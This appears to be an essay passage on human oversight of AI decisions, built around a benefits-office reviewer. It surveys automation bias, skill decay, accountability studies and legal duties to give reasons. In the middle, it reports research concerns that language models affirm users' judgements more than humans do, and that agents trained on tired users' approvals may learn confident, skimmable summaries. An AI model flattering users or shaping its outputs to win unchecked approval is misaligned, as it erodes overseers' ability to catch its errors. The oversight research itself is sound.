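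This matters most when the population changes. Suppose many new claimants belong to savings clubs, whose members each pay in every month and take turns receiving the whole pot. These payments are new to the system, which treats the pot as income. An officer who has only learned what family loans look like on a statement may not know what to do. One who works from the reason can ask how much the claimant still has to pay in, because that part of the pot resembles a loan.

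*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the philosophy of human control over machines, under which a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different were the reason different. By this definition, the officer who overturned the refusal tracks the duty to repay only if she would have let the refusal stand without that duty.

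But people do not always act on the reasons they give. Schauer gives the famous example of *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court barred state courts from enforcing private agreements that kept people of certain races from buying homes. The Court reasoned that enforcement by the courts turned private discrimination into action by the state. By that reasoning, it would also have had to find state action whenever someone with racist motives invoked trespass law or asked a court to carry out a will. It never went that far, and it avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases of this kind. A lawyer who had relied on the stated reason to predict those cases would have got them wrong.

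Defenders of requiring reasons can reply that a stated reason at least allows a prediction that someone can test. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes such a test for AI agents that record their choices. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a given change to the task would alter the choice. The same model then does the task in two fresh runs, one with the change and one without, and the examiner compares the results with the prediction. If the record implies that the choice will stay the same but it changes, the agent may have had a reason it didn't record, though missing context or erratic behaviour could produce the same result. Nobody has yet run this test on a real record. It also suits machines better than people, because an examiner can't make the officer forget the first file. An office could instead wait a few weeks and give her a different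 file in which the transfer is a gift.

Supporters of the outcome view might say that this is just another outcome test, and they would be right about changes the office can foresee, since it could have planted the gift without asking for her reasons. But it could not have planted a savings-club error before anyone there had heard of savings clubs. Until it plants one, her reasons are the only evidence of how she would handle such an error.

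### What the claimant needs to know

A claimant who reads only that her income is above the limit can do little except disagree. If the office also writes that it counted £400 received on 3 March, she can reply that the money was a loan and send proof.

EU law protects this interest through Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Fink and Gentile (2023) explain in *Article 41* that the EU's Court of Justice requires reasons clear enough for a court to assess whether the decision was legal, and for the person affected to see whether it is sound and contest it if not. They give the example of an officer who refuses someone entry to the EU because an AI system has labelled the person a security risk. If the officer can't tell what led to the label, the explanation amounts to "because the AI system said so", which fails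 the standard.

Article 41 binds only the EU's institutions and bodies. A general principle of EU law extends the duty to give reasons to national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law, but not to private companies. Our benefits office might therefore not be under the EU duty when it applies a purely national scheme, though national law often imposes a duty of its own.

Automation also makes the duty to give reasons harder to fulfil where it applies. Fink and Finck (2022), in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, concluded that the duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI but leaves several things unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. The final Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* calls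 this right nearly ineffective because even well-trained immigration officers are unlikely to fully understand how the AI influenced them. Mike (2026) considers explanations necessary for contesting automated decisions under the GDPR, but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight and rights to challenge.

American courts may also assess an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave. The leading case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), concerned an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The order stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Supreme Court set it aside because the commission had relied on judicial precedents that did not support it. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result on grounds drawn from its own experience, and won when the case returned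 to the Court in 1947. It had now given legally adequate reasons, but it had not necessarily become any better at regulating reorganisations.

The legal duty to give reasons is mainly about whether the decision is legitimate. It falls on the office rather than the individual officer, so a colleague could write the letter. *Potentials and challenges of large language models*, an article on administrative decisions, identifies circumstances in which authorities can also meet the duty with reasons generated by a language model. Such a letter might give the claimant everything she needs for an appeal, but it would not be evidence that the officer had understood the case.

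Defenders of requiring reasons can argue that part of the officer's job is to produce decisions that claimants can contest, and that she does this part badly if she can't explain her decisions. On this view, giving reasons is a second skill, alongside telling sound recommendations from unsound ones. The two skills are connected because claimants who know the reasons for a decision can aim their appeals at actual mistakes, and those appeals would give the officer some of the feedback she usually lacks.

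Bad grounds are also harder to find if nobody has to state any. Lumbroso discusses a 2024 study by the economists Stevenson and Doleac of how judges in Virginia sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. A ticked box told the judge when a low-risk defendant was recommended for an alternative to prison. Judges had to give written reasons for sentences outside the official guidelines, but a sentence counted as within them whether or not the judge followed the recommendation. Judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. No judge had to record why a particular defendant went to prison despite the ticked box, and the pattern became visible only in the statistics. Lumbroso notes that the study can't show whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap. But it does show that an office that requires reasons only when reviewers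 depart from a norm may get none for the decisions where they matter most, such as validated refusals.

### Answering for the decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, approach the need for reasons by asking who can be blamed for a bad decision. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and gender. They think she should have someone she can rightly hold responsible, partly as a matter of justice and partly because people who can be blamed have an incentive to take care. The system's developers may not have been able to foresee this ranking, and may have built the least biased system anyone could. Herbert, the manager who makes the final decision, is therefore a better candidate for responsibility.

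Herbert, however, is responsible for discriminating against April only if he is in a position to know that he is doing so. Philosophers call this requirement the epistemic condition. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if he has good grounds to trust the system and no explanation of its ranking, he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation would help even if it never mentioned race. If it showed that the system gave great weight to April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert could ask himself whether these were standing in for race.

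Herbert's position is worse when he and the system disagree. Suppose he had put April among the top three candidates, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary to follow either the system or his own judgment. Baum and colleagues accept that he can sometimes side with whichever has the better track record, but point out that the two records may be equally good, and that in hiring it is often hard to establish whether a past decision was a success.

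The argument is persuasive about what Herbert needs to receive, but there is much less in it about what he has to state. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that people who oversee an AI are effective if they have the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three are also enough for moral responsibility. An officer who studies the system's grounds, sees the mistake and overrides it without stating a reason could meet all four conditions.

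A duty to articulate reasons follows more directly from answerability, which means being able to give one's reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. Baum and colleagues think answerability would give April some of what she deserves, but that she should also be able to blame someone. A reviewer who can't say why she let a refusal stand can't answer for it in this sense, however much she knew at the time. But an officer can answer for a bad decision, since she can explain honestly and clearly that she refused a claim for a bad reason.

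In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. An AI offered each person six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the first nine situations its selection always included the right action, and in the last one every action led to a crash. People with only one option made the most accurate decisions, but they felt less responsible for a crash than those who had a choice. The researchers also asked for a reason after each decision, and participants gave sensible ones, for example that the camera had broken and the flight could not continue, even though, judging by their accuracy, they found the task hard. The participants were not experts, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Still, an office could not have identified the good decision-makers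 by checking whether they gave reasons.

### Four levels of articulation

"Giving reasons" can mean anything from picking a code in a menu to defending the decision in an interview. In the housing case, suppose the scheme pays only people with a monthly income below £1,400, and the claimant earns £1,150. The system counts a £400 transfer as income, arrives at £1,550 and recommends refusal. The officer overrides the recommendation, and the table gives her reasons in increasingly demanding forms.

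| Level | What the officer provides |
|---|---|
| Reason code | "04: income wrongly calculated." |
| Case-specific note | "The system counted £400 received on 3 March as income. This was a loan from the claimant's sister, and loans do not count. Her income for March was £1,150, which is below the limit." |
| What would have changed the decision | The note, and: "I would have let the refusal stand if the £400 had been a gift, or if she had had other income of £250 or more in March." |
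| Defence under questioning | All of the above, and answers to an examiner. She cites repayments of £50 in April and May as evidence of a loan. Without them, she says, she would have asked for a letter from the sister. She would count an advance on wages as income, because the claimant works it off instead of paying it back. |

A reason code takes seconds to enter and lets the office count how often officers blame the income calculation, but it doesn't show that the officer opened the bank statement. The note is more useful because anyone with the file can check the date, the amount and the rule. It would also be enough for most claimants who wanted to appeal. But the officer could have adapted it from a template, and it doesn't show which of its facts she relied on.

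Lumbroso holds that every consequential choice in delegated work should come with, at minimum, a statement of what would have changed the decision. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content, so a reviewer who names a condition for deciding otherwise is claiming that their approval was not a rubber stamp. For example, an officer who validates a refusal might write that she would have overridden it if the £400 had been a loan. An officer who validates everything could copy the same sentence, but an examiner can test both officers' claims by giving them a file in which the money was a loan and checking whether they override the refusal.

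When people are meant to state what would change their decision, they easily write something else. Lumbroso audited ten such statements from his own projects and found that all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead. The equivalent in a benefits office would be "if this is wrong, we will have to recover £2,000", which may be true but gives an examiner nothing to test.

Questioning is the hardest level to prepare for, because the examiner chooses the variations. The question about wages shows whether the officer understands why loans don't count or has only memorised that they don't. Questioning is also slow, and it favours fluent speakers over skilled reviewers who can't put their knowledge into words.

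### Reasons in samples

A moderate position is to test a reviewer's reasons when the office certifies them and in samples afterwards, without requiring a full defence of every decision. Courts already work in a similar way. Schauer observes that trial judges rule on objections with a single word, such as "sustained", and that trials would come to a standstill if they had to explain each ruling. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and the US Supreme Court doesn't explain why it declines to hear thousands of cases a year. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that although giving reasons is a hallmark of judging, many judicial decisions include no detailed reasons, or none at all. Lumbroso wants a record of every consequential choice but would test those records only periodically and in samples.

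Questioning an officer about some of her files takes much less time than having her write a note on every one. If she reviews 40 files a day and a case-specific note takes five minutes, the notes take three hours and twenty minutes a day. An examiner could question her about ten files for twenty minutes each in the same time, and would need to do so only a few times a year.

Ten files may be too few. If one in ten of her decisions rests on a bad ground, such as the green logo, a random sample of ten will include none of those decisions about 35% of the time. With a sample of 29, that falls to about 5%. The examiner should draw the files after she has decided them, so that she can't take special care over the ones to be checked, and should include refusals that she validated as well as her overrides.

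The arguments about luck and new cases concern the officer's general ability, so sampling her decisions addresses them, but it doesn't help a claimant whose file is not in the sample. The office would therefore still have to write a case-specific note for every refusal, though it could use just a reason code when it pays a claim. If the officer writes each note herself when she decides, the examiner can also question her about the reasons she gave at the time. Otherwise, she may barely remember the file weeks later, and may defend her decision with whatever reason then looks best.

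## Does competence lie in the reviewer or in the working conditions?

On a third view of competence, good review depends less on the reviewer than on the time, information, authority and practice the reviewer gets. Suppose the head of the benefits office raises the officer's caseload from 40 files a day to 120, which cuts her time for each file from about ten minutes to three and a half. She still knows as much about family loans as before, but she will probably catch fewer wrong refusals and have less to say about the ones she validates. That would make her look worse both to an examiner who counts her errors and to one who questions her reasons.

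### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer the most systematic version of this view in their four conditions for effective oversight, discussed earlier in connection with responsibility. The table gives an invented example of how a benefits office could undermine each condition.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How an office could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to change the decision or its effects | The system sends the refusal letter before the officer opens the file |
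| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and the available actions | The screen shows the recommendation but not the bank statement |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out | She checks files for seven hours without a break, and her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm, with due weight for other interests | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

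Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence off the list. They consider a person competent if she knows what to do to accomplish a task and can do it. Such a person is more likely to find out what she needs to know, stay attentive and use her powers well, and someone without competence is unlikely to be effective. But even a thoroughly competent officer can be ineffective when the office's document viewer is out of order.

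Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, but class only six as individual: training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias. The employer largely controls the training and much of the exhaustion. The other ten, such as time pressure and conflicting roles, concern the design of the system or the workplace. For example, a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

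A reviewer who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful recommendation stand to avoid writing one. An office that asks its reviewers for reasons should therefore make approving a recommended refusal as much work as overriding it.

The paper is conceptual, so its list of factors reflects what the researchers expect from earlier work rather than effects they measured. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions system require different kinds of knowledge and power. An office can use the four conditions to find out why its reviews are failing, but the conditions don't specify how much of each is enough.

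### Colleagues, developers and claimants

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, goes further and treats expertise itself as existing between people. She draws on the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who found evidence in radiology, policing, financial trading and law that experts produce their expertise through networks of social interaction. If that is right, the officer's ability to review depends on her relationships with other officers, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect. She may learn how to treat a savings-club payment by asking a colleague, and only the supplier may be able to tell her that the system misreads one bank's statements.

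Banks worries that AI weakens these relationships. A numerical risk score or a fluent paragraph gives an impression of certainty, so professionals may stop asking colleagues for advice. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and suggests that people who get used to this affirmation will tolerate less criticism from one another.

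Banks's essay is theoretical and does not compare the error rates of isolated and well-connected reviewers. Its strongest claim also seems exaggerated, since an officer who moves to another town still knows the rules on loans. But the essay's argument is a reason not to test an officer alone if she would ask someone for help when doing the job.

In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. They also wanted a clear description of their role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution to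 the work, and discussion with other reviewers. The workshops did not test whether meeting these requests would have helped them catch more errors.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) would not consider better working conditions enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them passed or proposed laws, and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, insisting that a human has discretion over the final decision, and requiring the human's involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of them, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

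In some of Green's examples, people trusted the machine too much. London police, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In other examples, people overrode the machine and made things worse. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. After reviewing studies of training, explicit instructions to verify the output, and explanations of the algorithm, Green had little hope that these would fix the problem.

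Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it only informs decisions that judges would have reached anyway. If it does alter sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so. He makes the same argument about overrides in general. If an agency expects its staff to correct an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it, because otherwise the staff get blamed for a system that their managers chose.

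Green would have each agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public review and approval before using it. In the housing case, the head of the office would have to show that officers with this system, this screen and this caseload catch enough wrong refusals. Langer and colleagues recommend similar empirical tests, but Green would use the results to decide whether to adopt the arrangement at all.

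His review also describes an exception, in which staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So people can sometimes do this work, but an office can't learn from an average across many studies whether its own staff can.

### Reviewers who are out of practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators practise less as machines become able to do more, and so are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, and sums up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

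A person who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the results of each step, often faster than anyone can read. As the agent keeps asking for permission to go on, the person starts to approve without looking, a habit known as approval fatigue. Because the person does less of the underlying work, they may lose the knowledge needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

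Some of the evidence they cite for these effects is preliminary, including users' own reports and early work on brain activity during essay writing. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines, by arguing that judging a web page is much easier than keeping track of an agent that is already acting. That explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

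Medicine offers more direct evidence that skills fade. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% in procedures done without the AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload might account for part of the fall.

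A sceptic can combine disuse with the AI's own progress into an argument that some reviewers cannot be competent whatever their conditions. Suppose the system is right about 95% of claims, and the officer, working alone, would be right about 80%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. The only options are to pay or refuse, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. In 4% of all claims the officer is right and the system wrong (0.80 × 0.05), and in 19% it is the other way round (0.95 × 0.20). When they disagree, she is therefore right only 4 times in 23, or about 17% of the time. If h is her accuracy and a is the system's, then:

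P(officer right, given that they disagree) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

This is above one half only when h is greater than a. An officer less accurate than the system would do harm by overriding it whenever she disagreed, and more harm as her skills faded and the system improved.

But she doesn't have to override it every time. Suppose that on claims involving family loans she is right 99% of the time and the system is still right 95% of the time. When they disagree about one of these claims, she is right about 84% of the time. She may also have a letter that nobody scanned into the system. The sceptic's argument therefore doesn't rule out a competent reviewer who is worse than the AI on average, but she has to know which files she is better at. Kahneman and Klein's finding that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy suggests this will be hard.

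### When a reliable AI begins to fail

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting steadily worse. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, after reading that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI's suggestions were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, participants also saw a visualisation from a different recording, a further sign that something had gone wrong.

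The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants caught 58% of the wrong suggestions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the participants did worse. They averaged almost 1.9 mistakes each, and at most one of those could have come from following the AI's single wrong suggestion, so they must have overridden at least 9% of its correct ones. Most reviewers of a good system will be in this position for most of their careers, and an employer who wants only the highest accuracy in such a period would do better to remove them.

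Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. This was meant to keep them thinking, and earlier research supported it. In a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, people judged defendants in a simulated legal process, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. The physicians showed no such benefit from answering first. In the last block, those who answered first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's suggestion first caught 65%.

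The physicians' final answers got worse from the first block to the last, but the answers they gave before seeing the AI's output stayed about as accurate. They could still classify heart sounds, but they gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

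This supports the view that conditions matter more than skill, since the same people did better when they could not see the AI's answer. It also suggests that an office should not rely on having reviewers make their own judgement first to protect them from bad advice, although recording that judgement would show what they thought before they saw the advice.

Real systems may fail more slowly, or only for some patients, and a physician in a clinic can examine the patient as well as listen to a recording. The AI always started out reliable and then got worse, so one that fails first and then improves could have a different effect. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians they could easily have missed a real difference.

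### What a good record predicts

A reviewer who has been right for years while the AI was mostly right may not catch its errors when it fails, partly because approving everything scores well when the AI is mostly right. In the earlier example, Reviewer A, who approved everything, scored higher than Reviewer B, who caught most of the errors. If the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 50% and both reviewers kept the same catch rates and false override rates, A would score 50% and B 85%.

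The automation bias experiment mentioned earlier, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, shows the same pattern in practice. The researchers simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
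|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups' accuracy differed by less than three points when the AI's suggestion was correct and by almost 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that had compared them only on correct suggestions would have seen little reason to prefer the most experienced group. Even that group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The simulated AI made far more mistakes than a hospital would accept from a real one, so the size of the drop in accuracy may differ in practice.

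AI assistance can similarly hide differences in skill. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Sports medicine experts improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, and clinicians outside the specialty improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. The gap between the groups shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 2.7.

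The non-specialists were still much easier to mislead. The AI led each non-specialist to misdiagnose an average of 4.5 scans they had diagnosed correctly without it, compared with 1.6 for each expert. With the AI, the non-specialists also cut their reading time from 16 seconds per scan to 9, while the experts took between 8 and 9 seconds with or without it. A manager who looked only at assisted accuracy could think the two groups were nearly interchangeable, and might not discover the difference until the AI got worse.

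Across all 40 clinicians, the AI corrected 833 diagnoses and made 132 correct ones wrong, so using it was clearly worthwhile. But when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had diagnosed correctly alone, the clinician gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. An office therefore can't identify its vulnerable reviewers by asking them. The clinicians worked in a laboratory and diagnosed only one ligament, so they may have read the scans faster and less carefully than they would for patients.

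The heart-sound experiment adds some evidence about differences between individuals. In the first block, the participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. With only ten answers each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, even if everyone were equally good. In the last block the standard deviation was 25 points, and chance would account for only about 16. So the physicians probably differed in their ability to resist a failing AI, but their scores showed little sign of this while the AI was working well. Some of the difference may have come from noticing the mismatched pictures, a cue that real failures might not provide.

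These results suggest that a reviewer's good record with a reliable AI is weak evidence that they will catch its failures, which strengthens the case for seeded errors.

### What changes with the conditions

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested one small feature of the situation, whether a mark appears to come from a colleague or an AI. They showed teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark and varied its apparent source at random. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, with exercises in their own subjects. The suggested mark was always five. For some teachers, this was harsh because the student had four of five answers right and deserved an eight. For others, it was generous because the student had one right and deserved a two.

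The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the suggested mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. For example, a gap of one mark with the colleague label would be 1.22 marks with the AI label. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

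The labels were assigned to teachers at random, so the teachers' skill can't explain the difference. The result is worrying for a benefits office, where a wrong refusal resembles the harsh mark. But the teachers were marking an exercise in an experiment, and the label affected how much they corrected the mark, not whether they could correct it.

Citations may have a larger effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. Physicians who had the right answer resisted wrong advice from the model 92% of the time when it had no citation and 35% of the time when it had one. Physicians were also more likely to accept correct advice when it had a citation. The paper grouped the advice by whether it had a citation, so the questions in the two groups may have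 differed in other ways.

Explanations from the AI can have a similar effect. In a 2025 field experiment by Lane and colleagues, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations either alone, with an AI's recommendations, or with both recommendations and written explanations. The explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their choices compared with the recommendations alone. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, some with explanations they could have used to spot the bias. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and still fell by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

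Information about how the AI did on similar earlier cases seems more useful. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 participants in which this information improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, although participants did not feel that they understood the system better. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A benefits office could tell its officer that the system is right about 95% of all refusals but only 60% of those that depend on money from relatives.

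An office could also hide the AI's answer on the cases where it is most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that the AI's suggestions had done more harm than good on 16 of the knee scans. Withholding its diagnosis on those scans would have prevented about 42% of the cases in which it misled a clinician and lost only about 3% of its corrections, but the clinicians' total mistakes would have fallen by only 8.6%. They calculated these figures from the two rounds they already had and did not test the change in a third.

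Kahneman and Klein consider feedback essential for learning a skill, but it may work less well when the learner also sees an AI's recommendations. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians received feedback from which they could have learned that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. Giving the benefits officer the results of appeals might therefore help her less than it would have helped her predecessors, who worked without AI recommendations.

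### What stays with the reviewer

Individual skill still matters. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, although everyone saw the same screen. The knee experts were misled about a third as often as the non-specialists. Attitudes may matter too. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the teacher experiment, cites work by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter in which attitudes towards AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic characteristic did. Sceptics in that work caught more errors. But they might just override more often, so an office would need to know their false override rate before hiring for scepticism.

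Good conditions can't make up for missing knowledge either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47%) on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More time and a better screen might have helped, but a physician who doesn't know the best treatment has little chance of noticing that the AI has missed it.

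People who locate competence in the reviewer can also say that bad conditions only hide it. The philosopher Sosa distinguishes a driver's underlying skill from the shape the driver is in and the state of the road. A good driver who has fallen asleep, or who is on ice, still has the skill but can't drive safely. By this reasoning, the officer with 120 files a day is competent, but the office has stopped her from showing it. That doesn't help her claimants, who need her to catch mistakes under the conditions she has. She may also lose the skill itself if she spends years approving recommendations she has no time to check. The reasoning would then no longer apply, and giving her ten minutes per file again would not immediately bring the skill back.

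An office can separate the influence of the reviewer from that of the working conditions by testing several officers under more than one set of conditions. In the invented results below, three officers each review 40 seeded errors at three and a half minutes per file and another 40 equally difficult ones at ten minutes per file.

| | Catch rate at 3.5 minutes | Catch rate at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
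| Officer 1 | 40% | 75% |
| Officer 2 | 35% | 70% |
| Officer 3 | 15% | 20% |

If the office had tested everyone only at the faster pace, it might have sent all three for retraining. Officers 1 and 2 mainly need more time, and a course would probably do little for them while they had to clear 120 files a day. Officer 3 misses most of the errors at either pace, so the office should find out what he doesn't know before it gives him more refusals to review.

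## Does asking for reasons improve or reveal judgement?

Officer 3 missed most of the seeded errors at both speeds. Before sending him on a course, the office might make all its officers write down a reason for every decision, hoping to make them more careful and to learn what Officer 3 is getting wrong. It could get one benefit without the other. An officer who has to write a note might check the file more thoroughly and still not know what made her suspicious. Or her note might describe her thinking accurately without improving her decisions.

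### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists distinguish two ways of holding people to account for their judgements. Under outcome accountability, a person answers for whether the judgement was correct. Under process accountability, she answers for how she reached it, whatever the result. A duty to give reasons is a form of process accountability.

Much of the early laboratory evidence favoured process accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had people judge the attitudes of others, and found that those who answered for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if, for example, the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that demanding accuracy adds pressure but no guidance. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen report in *Justifying the judgment process affects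 neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017) that people who answered for their method also used irrelevant information more often. A benefits officer who wants her note to look thorough might likewise count things that are irrelevant under the scheme's rules.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) give two reasons to doubt that such results carry over to real organisations. Participants in most of these experiments did not know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to think broadly enough to withstand any criticism. An officer usually knows what her manager wants to read and can write that. The experimenters also tended to interview the people who answered for their method, while some of those who answered for results got only a bonus for being right. The first group may have tried harder because they felt more respected.

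The effect of asking for reasons may also depend on the type of task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately and the person adds them up. It did not improve judgement in tasks where the pieces change one another's meaning. Working out a claimant's monthly income resembles the first kind of task, and deciding whether her family faces exceptional hardship probably resembles the second.

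Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to explain judgements did not make people more accurate. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice judgements, chosen at random, well enough for a stranger to reproduce them, and could win a voucher for doing so. This group ended up no more or less accurate than the others. A second experiment with a simpler formula gave the same result. People were, however, less confident about a judgement they had just had to explain.

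Putting some judgements into words may even make them worse. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014. They found a difference of 16 points when people wrote the description 20 minutes after the video, and only 4 points when they wrote it immediately. This is a possible concern for the reviewers who will have to confirm face matches under the AI Act, though they compare two pictures rather than rely on memory. It may matter less for reviewers of bank transfers, which are much easier to describe than faces.

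### A ten-month test

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 people who spent ten months forecasting political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone in the main experiment received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally (the hybrid condition).

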